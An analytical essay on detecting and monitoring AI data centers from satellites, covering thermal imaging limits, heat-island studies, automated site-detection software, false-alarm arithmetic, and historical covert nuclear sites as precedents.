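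Sunlight can warm a surface more than a data center does. On a June morning during the 2026 heatwave in western Europe, a satellite measured 48°C on the ground in Madrid, and ESA's *Europe feels the heat beneath our feet* (2026) explains that rock, sand and asphalt get considerably hotter than the air. A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

temperature rise = heat gained per m² ÷ heat lost per m² per degree

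In a light breeze, an outdoor surface loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree it warms, according to the science writer Andy Masley. At the higher rate, a white roof that absorbs 300 watts per square meter of sunlight would warm by about 20 K. A wind strong enough to double the heat loss per degree would halve the warming. A dark roof can absorb three times as much sunlight as the white one.

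The computers under the roof have much less effect on the thermal image. A well-insulated roof lets through around 0.2 watts per square meter for each kelvin of difference between inside and outside. If the hall is 20 K warmer than the outdoor air, 4 watts per square meter pass through the roof and warm its outer surface by about 0.3 K. A thermal camera can barely detect the racks through the roof, so the analyst has to look at the cooling equipment.

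Images taken at night avoid direct sunlight, but pavement and masonry stay warm for hours after sunset. NASA's ECOSTRESS instrument on the International Space Station imaged Dallas and Fort Worth at 7:17 on a June morning, when streets and buildings were up to 10°C warmer than the outskirts.

### The plume is nearly invisible

Most of a data center's heat leaves in warm air, which a thermal satellite hardly records. The sensor uses wavelengths at which air is transparent enough for it to detect the ground, and air emits little at those wavelengths for the same reason. The sensor mainly detects the warm coils, fans and metal housings that the air passes on its way out.

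Between June and October 2025, researchers measured the plume of warm air from four Phoenix-area data centers of 36 to 169 MW by driving cars with fast-response thermometers around the sites. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air left the cooling equipment 8 to 14°C warmer than its surroundings. Downwind air was only 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than upwind air on average, and 2.2°C at most, and the warming was detectable up to about 500 m away. A satellite would have to detect the plume indirectly, from any slight warming it caused in the ground.

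A row of cooling equipment that measures 20 by 100 m and is 10 K warmer than its surroundings radiates about 120 kW more than it would at the surrounding temperature. If fan openings cover half its area, the air passing through could carry away all the heat of a 100 MW site. The extra radiation would be about a thousandth of that heat, so an analyst can't measure the site's load by adding up the radiation.

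Cooling towers are harder to interpret than dry equipment. On a hot, dry day, evaporation can make the air leaving a tower cooler than the air around it, so a tower under heavy load may not look warm. In cold weather, the droplets in a tower's visible plume emit infrared radiation, and a thick plume can hide the tower beneath it.

### One cooling row at four resolutions

When a warm object is smaller than a pixel, the sensor averages it with the ground around it. For small temperature differences:

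rise in the pixel ≈ share of the pixel that the object fills × its temperature difference

The same row covers 2,000 square meters, a fifth of a Landsat pixel, so it raises that pixel's temperature by about 2 K. In the table, MODIS is an instrument on two NASA satellites, and HotSat-2 is SatVu's commercial satellite.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Share of the pixel filled | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | All of it, away from the row's edges | About 10 K |
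| ECOSTRESS | About 70 m | 29% | 2.9 K |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 20% | 2 K |
| MODIS | About 1 km | 0.2% | 0.02 K |

These are best cases for the coarse sensors. If the row lay where four Landsat pixels meet, each would warm by only about 0.5 K. Even the full 2 K is much less than the 10°C that separated ordinary streets from the outskirts of Dallas. An analyst could still notice the warming by comparing the pixel with its earlier readings, but would then have to rule out new pavement as the cause.

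At 3.5 m, the row covers about 160 pixels and is nearly six pixels wide, so most of those pixels show almost the full 10 K. The analyst can also see the row's shape and compare it with an identical row next to it. Individual fans are still too small to resolve, except the largest ones on cooling towers and dry coolers.

### The Rockdale image

The best-known thermal satellite image of a large computing site shows warm rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards at a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, released it on December 16, 2025. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a 700 MW mine in Rockdale.

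SatVu described the image as revealing "near-real-time activity", although it was about two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* says the image came from HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite worked from June to December 2023, so SatVu must have taken the image in those months.

SatVu says the image clearly shows which parts of the mine were active and which were dormant. This is plausible for outdoor equipment, because even a transformer, which typically turns less than 1% of the power it carries into heat, can become noticeably warm under load. But SatVu published no temperatures, capture date or power records with the image, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. A cool patch could be an idle chiller, bare metal or equipment in shade. Comparing the image with the mine's power log for that hour would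 have been a good test.

A SatVu vice president told Payload that thermal images show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure", which is doubtful for an insulated roof. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that the company can detect a data center going live days or weeks before any announcement, and that its monitoring works regardless of weather. SatVu had no working satellite at the time, and its only supporting image of a data center was the one of Rockdale. Cloud also limits its satellites. Customers who place high-priority orders through a reseller must accept up to 100% cloud cover, according to UP42's *SatVu*.

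### HotSat-2 so far

HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026. *HOTSAT-2*, its entry in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database, lists it as operational, in an orbit that crosses the equator at local noon. It therefore takes daytime images when the sun is strongest and nighttime images around midnight, when data center equipment should be easier to distinguish.

The first images SatVu released showed two oil refineries and a gas liquefaction plant. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that the satellite recorded activity at a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. The date makes this case better documented than Rockdale, though a refinery's furnaces are far hotter than a chiller. SatVu also says that the gas plant, Gorgon in Australia, was running at 50% of capacity, but does not provide its method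 or the plant's records.

HotSat-2 has imaged at least one data center, in Abilene, Texas. UP42 displays the image without a date, temperatures or an analysis. If it shows the Stargate campus, it could be a good test of the method, because the eight halls have nearly the same design and Oracle has said how many were in service by September 2026. An analyst could check whether the warm halls were the ones in service on the day of the image. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

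SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* describes a product in which the coldest pixel in each image is zero and higher numbers are warmer, so the same number can mean different temperatures on different days. UP42 now also offers brightness temperatures, which would let an analyst compare one row of chillers across a series of images, after allowing for the weather.

### The "data heat island"

Several groups have used free satellite data to look for warming around data centers. But a data center usually replaces plants and soil with roofs and pavement, which would warm the site even with no computers running. A poster from HAQAST, a NASA applied science team, shows Landsat images in which the QTS Atlanta 1 data center is visibly warmer than its surroundings, and treats this as a guide to the heat the facility emits. The poster does not compare the site with an image from before construction or with a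 similar warehouse, so the warmth could come largely from the sun.

A much larger study attracted wide press coverage in 2026. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used MODIS temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500 m grid. They started with more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, which gave 6,733 data points after they removed outliers and problematic data. They then compared the temperature in the month when each site opened, T₀, with the average over the previous k months:

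change = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) ÷ k

After seasonal effects were removed, the measured temperature rise averaged 2.07°C relative to the previous five years, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1°C. Baselines of one to ten years gave almost the same average. A rise of 1°C extended 4.5 km from the sites.

Marinoni and colleagues attribute the warming to the data centers' heat, but they had no control sites and did not correct for land cover. They excluded dense urban areas, which reduced interference from other city activity but probably also raised the share of sites where a data center had replaced vegetation.

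Masley argues that the buildings alone could produce the 2°C. If roofs and pavement are 20°C warmer than grass, 25,000 square meters of them in a 500 m pixel would raise its average by 2°C:

25,000 ÷ 250,000 × 20°C = 2°C

Masley also compares the heat available with the heat needed to produce the warming. A heat output of 100 MW, spread evenly over a circle of 1.6 km radius, is 12.5 watts per square meter. Even if all of it went into the ground, it would warm the surface by about 1.25°C, less than the 1.5°C the study found at that distance. Masley estimates that 2 to 5% would reach the ground, which would account for 1 to 3% of the warming.

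Most of the sites were much smaller than 100 MW. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, Judge (2026) puts them at around 10 to 20 MW and notes that they predate the AI boom. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, but a simple calculation supports the criticism. Heat from a 15 MW site, spread over a circle of 4.5 km radius, averages about 0.24 watts per square meter. Even if all of it went into the ground, the surface would warm by about 0.02°C, a fiftieth of the reported 1°C. Waste heat therefore can't explain the warming several kilometers away. New roads and buildings are a better explanation, since data centers are often built in areas that are developing anyway.

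The critics have not explained why the temperature in the study jumps in the month that a site opens, when construction should have changed the land months earlier. Masley first suggested that roofs and parking lots went in last, then dropped the point about roofs after hearing from people who know construction, and now calls the jump a mystery. Waste heat doesn't explain it well either, because operators fill data centers gradually. The opening dates may be unreliable, but neither critic has repeated the analysis with better dates or with warehouses as controls.

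### A 12 MW data center in Uruguay

A smaller investigation by Amenaza Roboto, published by the Pulitzer Center, did try to separate the two causes at a data center in Pando, Uruguay, owned by the state telecommunications company Antel. The site has a maximum capacity of 12 MW, and one of its four server rooms was empty when the reporters visited.

One study compared Landsat temperatures from 2000 to 2013, before a data center existed, with those from 2017 to 2025, when it was running. A postal depot and a textile warehouse nearby served as controls. The statistical model used 32,861 readings and accounted for vegetation, built surfaces, distance from the building and time.

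| Part of the warming at Pando | Amount |
|---|---|
| Background trend | About 0.2°C |
| Change of land cover | About 1.6°C |
| Operation of the data center | 0.32°C |
| Total | 2.1°C |

The total is close to the average that Marinoni and colleagues found, but only about 15% of it comes from operation. The ground around the data center stayed about as warm as the building for the first 150 m, whereas the temperature around the warehouses fell with distance. The reporters interpret the warm ground as a sign that the cooling equipment had spread heat.

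This is the best evidence so far that Landsat can detect the operation of a modest data center, but it comes from a single site. The reporters give odds of less than one in a billion that the 0.32°C arose by chance. Such odds can be misleading, because neighboring readings from the same image are not independent and the model can't average out the peculiarities of one building. If the data center's roof material differs from the warehouses' in a way that the model misses, some of the 0.32°C could come from sunlight. The reporters also used 30 m pixels derived from 100 m measurements, so the 150 m zone is only one and a half original pixels wide.

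The reporters needed years of images to find an effect of a third of a degree, so a single Landsat image would be unlikely to show whether this data center was running. A bigger site would be easier to assess if it released its heat over a similarly small area. ECOSTRESS might help because it passes over at different hours, including at night, though it covers only latitudes between 52° north and 52° south, according to AWS's *NASA ECOSTRESS Project*. No comparable ECOSTRESS study of data centers appears to exist.

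### Running, idle or mining bitcoin

A sharp thermal image taken at night should be able to show that a site with ordinary outdoor cooling is running. The evidence would be most convincing at a campus with several identical rows, some warm and some cold, because differences in material or weather couldn't easily explain the contrast. Aircraft and drones have produced useful evidence of this kind, including images of hot turbines in Memphis and cold chillers at Vineland. For satellites, the public evidence still consists mostly of a vendor's claims.

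*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day. That test may work poorly from above, because the roof heats up in the sun and air-cooled equipment warms and cools with the outdoor air. A steady temperature difference between the cooling equipment and its surroundings over many nights would be a better sign.

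Load is harder to estimate than operating status because an image shows roughly how much the air warms but not how much air the fans move. If the fans slow to half speed and the air still warms by 10 K, a row that was removing 100 MW now removes about 50 MW but looks much the same. Counting warm units helps if the operator switches off the ones it doesn't need. At Colossus 2, where each chiller in the September 2025 image could support about 1.7 MW of IT power, 60 warm chillers would suggest a load of no more than about 100 MW. But if the operator runs every chiller at low output, the count is a poor guide to the load. An analyst could calibrate the method at a site that publishes its hourly power use, though nobody seems to have done so.

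Heat is even less informative about what the computers are doing. The Riot mine's 700 MW is not far below the 824 MW of IT power at Stargate Abilene, and both sites release their heat at modest temperatures through large arrays of cooling equipment. If the cooling designs were similar, an analyst might not be able to tell a bitcoin mine from a training cluster in a thermal image.

A long series of thermal images might help distinguish bitcoin mines from AI data centers. Miners in Texas often shut down when electricity is expensive, so a site that went cold on several afternoons of high prices is more likely to be a mine. But an AI company could also pause its work at those times, and a mine with cheap power might never shut down. Some sites also change use, as when Core Scientific began converting its bitcoin mine in Denton for AI. In thermal images, such a conversion could look like a long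 shutdown followed by a return to normal.

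## Tests of automated search over large areas

Thermal images and equipment counts are useful only after someone has chosen a place to look. Searching a whole country for an unknown data center could involve checking a million large buildings, so software would have to do most of the checking. Researchers have tested suitable software on construction sites, power plants, brick kilns and solar roofs, but apparently not yet on data centers.

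### How people find sites now

Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after news reports had narrowed the search to about 1,900 square kilometers. It had more direct leads for other sites. The data company Aterio reported one called Goodnight, and Stargate Abilene was already in Epoch AI's database of chip clusters. When images of the likely area don't reveal a site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents, such as a permit that gives the address.

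Mondal, Patel and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* that experts need six to eight hours to scan 3,600 square kilometers for kilns by eye, and would need more than 7,000 hours to scan India. The satellite company BlackSky says a full-time analyst can search at most 10,000 square kilometers a day. At that rate, one analyst would need more than 50 years of working days to search all the world's land outside Antarctica once.

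Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. It bases the world total on a separate database of AI chip sales. The project favors large sites and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, which helps explain the gap.

Most sites in the database are in the United States. When it had 86 sites, only three were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) listed 75 sites on August 4, and the database, which is still growing, now has 96.

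The confidence interval is too wide for a comparison of the catalogue with chip sales to reveal a covert site. The biggest listed sites hold around a million H100e each, so a hidden one with 100,000 H100e would fall within the margin of error.

### How the software works

The closest published work to an automated search for data centers comes from SMART, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA created the program because analysts can't keep up with the images from so many satellites. IARPA's *SMART* gives heavy construction and crop growth as examples of what the program's software should find and follow.

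Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues (2023) describe the first task in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*. The software receives a region's boundary and a range of dates. It must find every heavy construction site larger than 8,000 square meters, outline it, and identify its phase on each date. It must also choose its own images, including cloudy and flawed ones, as it would in real use.

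The software first makes the images comparable. Landsat 8, Sentinel-2 and the commercial WorldView satellites have different pixel sizes, view the ground from different angles and record colors differently. If two Sentinel-2 images are misaligned by two pixels, a wall seems to move by 20 m, which could look like construction. The software therefore aligns the images, corrects for the atmosphere and adjusts the colors so that an unchanged roof looks much the same in images from every satellite.

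*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage search. The first stage works at a resolution of 10 m and combines each satellite's images into one median image a year, which removes most clouds. A neural network then scores every pixel for signs of construction. The program joins high-scoring pixels into outlines and drops any smaller than 7,200 square meters or larger than 8 square kilometers.

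In the second stage, another network examines the remaining places at 2 m resolution. It uses all available WorldView images and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image of each month. It labels the construction phase and rejects places where it detects neither site preparation nor active building.

Both size limits could exclude data centers. A 10 MW AI data center can fit in a hall of about 2,000 square meters, so the program would drop it if the builders disturbed little of the surrounding ground. The Federation of American Scientists describes Meta's planned Hyperion campus as almost the size of Manhattan, which is about 59 square kilometers. The program would drop that too if it outlined the whole campus as one site. The limits are easy to change, but a lower minimum would let in many more small building projects.

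Analysts would still have to check the results. They could use the software's scores to rank the remaining places and buy sharp images of the most suspicious ones first. They would also have to work out what each building is, because SMART classes factories, warehouses, hospitals and apartment blocks all as heavy construction.

### What a series of images adds

A single image can show bare ground but may not show whether it is a plowed field, a quarry or the start of a factory. SMART's rules make this harder by excluding single-family houses, sports fields and roads. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) notes that separating these from large industrial and commercial projects requires images from several dates. Its model, developed at BlackSky, examines ten images at a time from the beginning, middle and end of a period. The paper shows successful detections in Jacksonville,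 Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, but reports no scores.

Greenwell, Crall and colleagues (2024), in *WATCH*, measured the effect of using more dates and more satellites. They tested a network on free images from Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 and scored it partly by F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of real sites that the software finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real:

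F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Training the network on 11 dates instead of 7 raised F1 from 39% to 45%, although a change in another training setting may explain part of the gain. The trained network performed about equally well with 5 to 15 dates spread over six years. A few well-spaced images therefore seem to provide most of the benefit for finding sites, though more frequent images would still help to date each stage.

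Combining images from Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 also helped. The best version of the network reached an F1 of 43% with both, 38% with Landsat 8 alone and 34% with Sentinel-2 alone. Sentinel-2 probably did worse, despite its sharper images, because the test period began in 2014, before the satellite was in orbit.

Even with a long series, this software would probably miss a data center in a converted factory, because it looks for new construction.

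### Scores on heavy construction

Across 17 regions, the best version of WATCH had a mean F1 of 43%. Software that found 80% of the sites with a precision of 30% would score about the same. Scores ranged from 0% in Peru to 71% in Bahrain, and from 8% to 59% within the United States. IARPA released the 17 regions for training and validation, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would do in an unfamiliar country.

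False detections covered an average of 2.5% of each region. In a country of 100,000 square kilometers, that would be 2,500 square kilometers. At $22.50 per square kilometer, archive images of that area would cost about $56,000, compared with $2.25 million for the whole country. The actual saving would be smaller, because the false detections would be scattered and the minimum order is about 25 square kilometers.

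The model did far better on another measure from the same test, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it scores a random construction pixel higher than a random ordinary one. The AUC averaged 98% and was nearly as high in the Peruvian region where F1 was zero. Ordinary pixels are so much more numerous that the small fraction with high scores can outnumber all the construction pixels. A data center detector with a high AUC could fail in the same way.

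The test also depends on how well people labeled the images. Goldberg and colleagues found that official construction records were often incomplete or unavailable, so annotators had to search more than seven years of images for sites. If the software found a site they had missed, the detection would count as a false alarm. The program had planned more detailed phases but reduced them to four because annotators couldn't reliably tell the finer ones apart in the available images.

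A larger model from 2026 might score much higher than WATCH. WATCH has only 2 million parameters, and Greenwell and colleagues trained it on a single graphics processor.

### Recognizing a type of site

Software that finds construction would still have to distinguish data centers from other large buildings. Researchers have worked on similar problems with power plants. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reviews 185 studies published by March 2020 that used machine learning to extract information about energy from images. According to the review, software can map the buildings of an entire US state within a few hours on inexpensive hardware, so computing time shouldn't be the main obstacle.

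Mommert, Scheibenreif and colleagues (2021), in *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning*, trained a network on Sentinel-2 images of 450 European power plants and of random places nearby. The network classified each image as one of ten types of plant or as "background". Its mean accuracy was 90%, but it correctly identified only 77% of the background images, mistaking the rest for power plants. Each image covered one square kilometer. At the same error rate, a search of the European Union's roughly 4 million square kilometers would produce about 900,000 false alarms.

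Even the 90% figure is probably too high for plants the network has never seen. Mommert and colleagues used about ten images of each plant and split them at random, so the same plant could appear in both the training and test data.

The network also classified how each plant was cooled. It was right 99% of the time for plants that use river or sea water, since the water is easy to see, but only 70% of the time for mechanical draft towers, which have fans like the towers at many data centers. Mommert and colleagues explain that mechanical draft towers can resemble other structures at this resolution. The sample contained only 22 examples, so more data might help, but a 5.5 m fan would still be smaller than a pixel.

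The study of brick kilns by Mondal and colleagues is a better test of a real search. They used images with pixels about 1 m wide and trained a network on kilns in Bangladesh, then tested it around Delhi, with and without local examples:

| Training images | Test area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Bangladesh | 94% | 93% |
| Bangladesh | Delhi | 87% | 66% |
| Bangladesh and 5% of the Delhi images | Delhi | 90% | 81% |
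| Bangladesh and 10% of the Delhi images | Delhi | 92% | 84% |
| Bangladesh and 50% of the Delhi images | Delhi | 94% | 85% |

Automated search missed far more kilns when it was applied to a new region, and adding a modest number of local examples reversed much of that increase. The same fix would be difficult for covert data centers because a searcher may have few confirmed examples from the country in question.

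Mondal and colleagues then searched 276,000 square kilometers in 28 Indian districts. They checked every detection by hand and confirmed 7,277 kilns and 1,628 false alarms, a precision of 82%. Precision ranged from 55% to 95% across districts. They couldn't measure recall, the share of kilns they had found, because nobody knew how many kilns there were. A search for covert data centers would have the same problem.

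The network mistook power plants for kilns in 33 of 4,738 test images of power plants, because both have chimneys. After Mondal and colleagues trained it on other power plant images, it made only one such mistake. Developers could train a data center detector on images of warehouses, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines in the same way, though the mines would probably remain the hardest to rule out.

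A more recent test, described in *Spatio-Temporal Detection of Photovoltaic Systems on Industrial Building Rooftops Using Satellite Imagery* (Bruch, Knoth and colleagues, 2026), used Sentinel-2 images to detect solar panels on industrial roofs in Germany. The model found 83.5% of the roofs with panels and wrongly flagged 12.7% of those without. When the researchers left one German state at a time out of the training data, accuracy in that state ranged from 74% in Hesse to 91% in Hamburg. The model received the median of the three clearest images of each roof, so the test didn't follow change over time, despite the paper's title.

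Half the roofs in the data had panels, which makes the model look more precise than it would be in most real searches. Its precision would be about 87% on such a balanced sample, but about 42% if only one roof in ten had panels.

Bruch and colleagues' model identifies panels by how they reflect infrared light, so their shape doesn't need to be visible. The pale roof of a data hall has no comparable signature, since a warehouse may use the same material. But their tool also flags roofs unlike those in its training data so that a person can check them, which would be useful in any search.

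Worldwide searches are already possible for some distinctive structures. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines in high-resolution images from 2024, and dated their construction as far back as October 2017. It describes filtering out false positives as a laborious part of making such maps, and used a second model to do it.

### A detector for data centers

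In spring 2026, the Federation of American Scientists called automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual". It would need many training images, and data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial sites. This still seems to be true, as no published detector trained on data centers was known by early December 2026, although companies or intelligence agencies may have unpublished ones. BlackSky has a contract with the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to detect large infrastructure changes automatically, and this kind of detection could at least flag a new campus.

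Training examples are scarce. Epoch AI covers 96 sites, while SMART's main dataset has 1,174 fully labeled construction sites and the Indian study used about 2,700 labeled kiln images. Ordinary data centers could supply more examples, but they have less cooling equipment for their size, so a detector trained mainly on them might miss the distinctive features of AI sites. A detector trained on American campuses might also perform poorly in China, where substations are often indoors.

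Image foundation models could reduce the need for labels. These models learn from large collections of images and convert each patch of ground into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Patches that look alike get similar embeddings. Earth Genome's *Cows going global* describes using embeddings to find livestock farms. The group starts with a few known farms, retrieves the patches with the most similar embeddings, and trains a small classifier on the examples it collects.

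The same method could start from Epoch AI's list, but Earth Genome uses Sentinel-2 images, which are too coarse to show most of a data hall's equipment clearly. The closest matches would therefore probably include many warehouses. Sharper images would help but cost much more.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, might eventually help analysts review the results. In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) turned SMART's labels into training data for such a model. They paired 21,837 Sentinel-2 images with 65,511 questions and answers, and created about 2.3 million comparisons between two dates at the same site.

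They would like such a model to identify a finished building as "likely a data center". It can't learn to do this from their training material, because the labels only distinguish broad types such as commercial, industrial and residential. They also report no final test results, so their work doesn't yet show how often such a model would be right.

### Ten sites among a million buildings

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are very rare. The kiln detector had a precision of 82% partly because the districts contained thousands of kilns. If they had contained only ten, the same 1,628 false alarms would have reduced its precision to about half a percent.

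Suppose that ten covert data centers are hidden among a million large buildings. The million is an illustration, and far below the 2.75 billion buildings of all sizes on the world map that Maruccia describes in *Machine learning just helped researchers create the biggest 3D map of buildings*. A detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings:

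covert sites flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

ordinary buildings flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. Buying one archive image for each, at the $560 minimum, would cost about $5.6 million.

If a second, independent test of equal quality checked every flagged building, it would keep about eight of the nine covert sites (90%) and about 100 of the 10,000 ordinary buildings (1%). Roughly one in 13 of the remaining alarms would be real, and sharp images of all the remaining buildings would cost about $60,000.

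This improvement depends heavily on independence. An ordinary building that fools the first test must be no more likely than any other to fool the second. Cryptocurrency mines could easily violate this condition. If the first test looks for fans and the second for heat at night, a mine may fool both. The effect is easy to calculate for two tests with the same false positive rate, f, whose errors have a correlation of r:

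share of ordinary buildings flagged by both = f² + r × f × (1 − f)

The table uses this formula and assumes the same correlation in how the tests respond to covert sites.

| Tests | Covert sites flagged | Ordinary buildings flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two independent tests | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Two tests, correlation of 0.1 | 8.2 | 1,090 | 0.7% |
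| Two tests, correlation of 0.3 | 8.4 | 3,070 | 0.3% |
| Two independent tests, covert sites look ordinary to both | 0.001 | 100 | 0.001% |

A correlation of just 0.1 makes the number of false alarms about 11 times as large. Running the same detector on more images is unlikely to solve this problem. A warehouse whose rooftop equipment looks like chillers in May will probably look the same in June, so the two results are far from independent. A different kind of evidence, such as electricity records, would help more if it ruled out the buildings that the detector had wrongly flagged.

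Disguise causes a different kind of failure, in which the search misses covert sites but its results look normal. An owner who released the heat into a river could remove both the fans and the hot equipment that a thermal camera would detect. The two tests would still flag about 100 ordinary buildings, but none of the covert sites. The detector's measured recall would not reflect these misses, because the known sites used to measure it had no disguise.

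A series of images can reduce the number of buildings to check by showing which are new. If only 5% of the million buildings went up after an agreement took effect, the first detector would examine 50,000 and produce about 500 false alarms instead of 10,000. It would still flag nine of the ten covert sites if all were in new buildings, but only four or five if half were in older ones.

A good tip reduces the number of false alarms much further. If a leak narrowed the location of one covert site to a county with 200 large buildings, the first detector alone would have a 90% chance of flagging the site if it were undisguised, and would produce about two false alarms.

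## Hidden and disguised facilities in the historical record

No covert AI data center is publicly known, so the closest precedents are secret nuclear plants. Several governments have built such plants while satellites passed overhead, and later disclosures revealed how much the images had not shown. US analysts found one of these plants, Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, after a tip pointed them to one region.

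### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

The main official account is *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). US agencies had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably about nuclear work, but they didn't know where the work was. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates River.

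The project was several years old by then. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later used satellite images to determine that construction began between April 26 and August 4, 2001 (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2008). But when US analysts went back through their archive, the only high-quality image they found showed a building already complete on the outside. It had no visible sign of the heavy electrical supply, large ventilation system or cooling system they would have expected at a reactor.

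Disguise was part of the reason. Syria had put thin walls and a light roof around the finished reactor hall, which hid a profile much like that of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. The site was also in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from below.

The breakthrough came in spring 2007, when the United States acquired dozens of ground-level photographs of the building, inside and out. They showed the reactor vessel under construction and the pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods. Analysts confirmed that it was the same building by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images. The officials refused to say how the United States got the photographs.

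Outsiders therefore took about four years to notice the building and at least another year to identify it. Syria finished the pump house and the cooling pipeline in early August 2007, and the officials thought the reactor could start at any time after that, although it probably needed weeks or months of testing. Israel bombed the reactor on September 6.

The cooling system was eventually visible from above, but it was among the last things to appear and could pass for ordinary waterworks. Pipes ran up the canyon from the river to an underground tank, and a separate pipe was to carry the hot water back. A second IAEA report titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) found that the pumps could cool a reactor producing 25 MW of heat. Syria claimed that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant, but no pipe connected them to the plant before the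 bombing. Syria also said the building was for missiles, which would not have needed so much water. The cooling equipment was therefore good evidence once inspectors had a specific claim to test against it.

Syria removed equipment from the ruins under tarpaulins, blew up what remained on October 10 and buried the debris. The first sharp commercial image the IAEA could find from after the strike dates from October 24, when Syria had already cleared the site. Governments had images from the weeks in between, which showed concrete structures that matched the inside of a reactor.

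Even so, the IAEA took years to reach a firm conclusion. In 2008 it could not exclude a non-nuclear use, and in 2009 it still could not determine what the building was (IAEA, 2009). In its 2011 report, the agency called the building "very likely" a reactor. By then its evidence included particles of chemically processed uranium from the site and suspicious purchasing records. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration, and the commission stopped the deliveries after the bombing. Final confirmation came in 2026, when excavation under a new Syrian government exposed the reactor's cooling infrastructure (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

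### Natanz and Fordow

At Natanz, Iran built a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. The construction was in plain view, but Iran hid the plant's purpose. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site, describing it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, published commercial satellite images and argued that the plant was for enrichment. The images showed huge halls under construction in open pits, which Iran later roofed over and covered with earth. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003.

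Exiles supplied the location of Natanz, and images helped correct the description of the plant. An analyst who first looked after Iran had covered the halls would have seen much less. The exiles made the site public in 2002, but US intelligence may have known about it earlier.

Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on September 21, 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their governments already knew of it. US officials said they had watched the site for several years while they gathered evidence of its purpose. Those governments have not published the evidence that convinced them, so it is unclear how much of it came from images.

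Images were more clearly useful for checking Iran's account afterward. Iran told inspectors that construction had begun in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA found commercial images showing work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The images could date the digging but couldn't show whether the tunnels were for centrifuges, missiles or storage.

A similar dispute continues over tunnels under Mount Kolang Gaz La, near Natanz. Iran said in 2020 that it would assemble centrifuges there. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025*, analysts estimate that the halls are 80 to 100 m deep, deeper than Fordow, and some suspect a covert enrichment plant or uranium store. Images show roads and a security wall. As of September 2025, no IAEA inspector had been inside.

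### What the record leaves out

The historical record includes only the sites that somebody found, so it probably makes detection look easier than it is.

At the 2008 briefing on Syria's reactor, a reporter asked where the uranium would have come from and whether the United States had located a Syrian source. The officials had nothing they could share. The IAEA asked to visit three other sites that might be connected to the reactor, but in 2011 it still could not say what they were for. Samples taken from one of them in 2024 contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2025).

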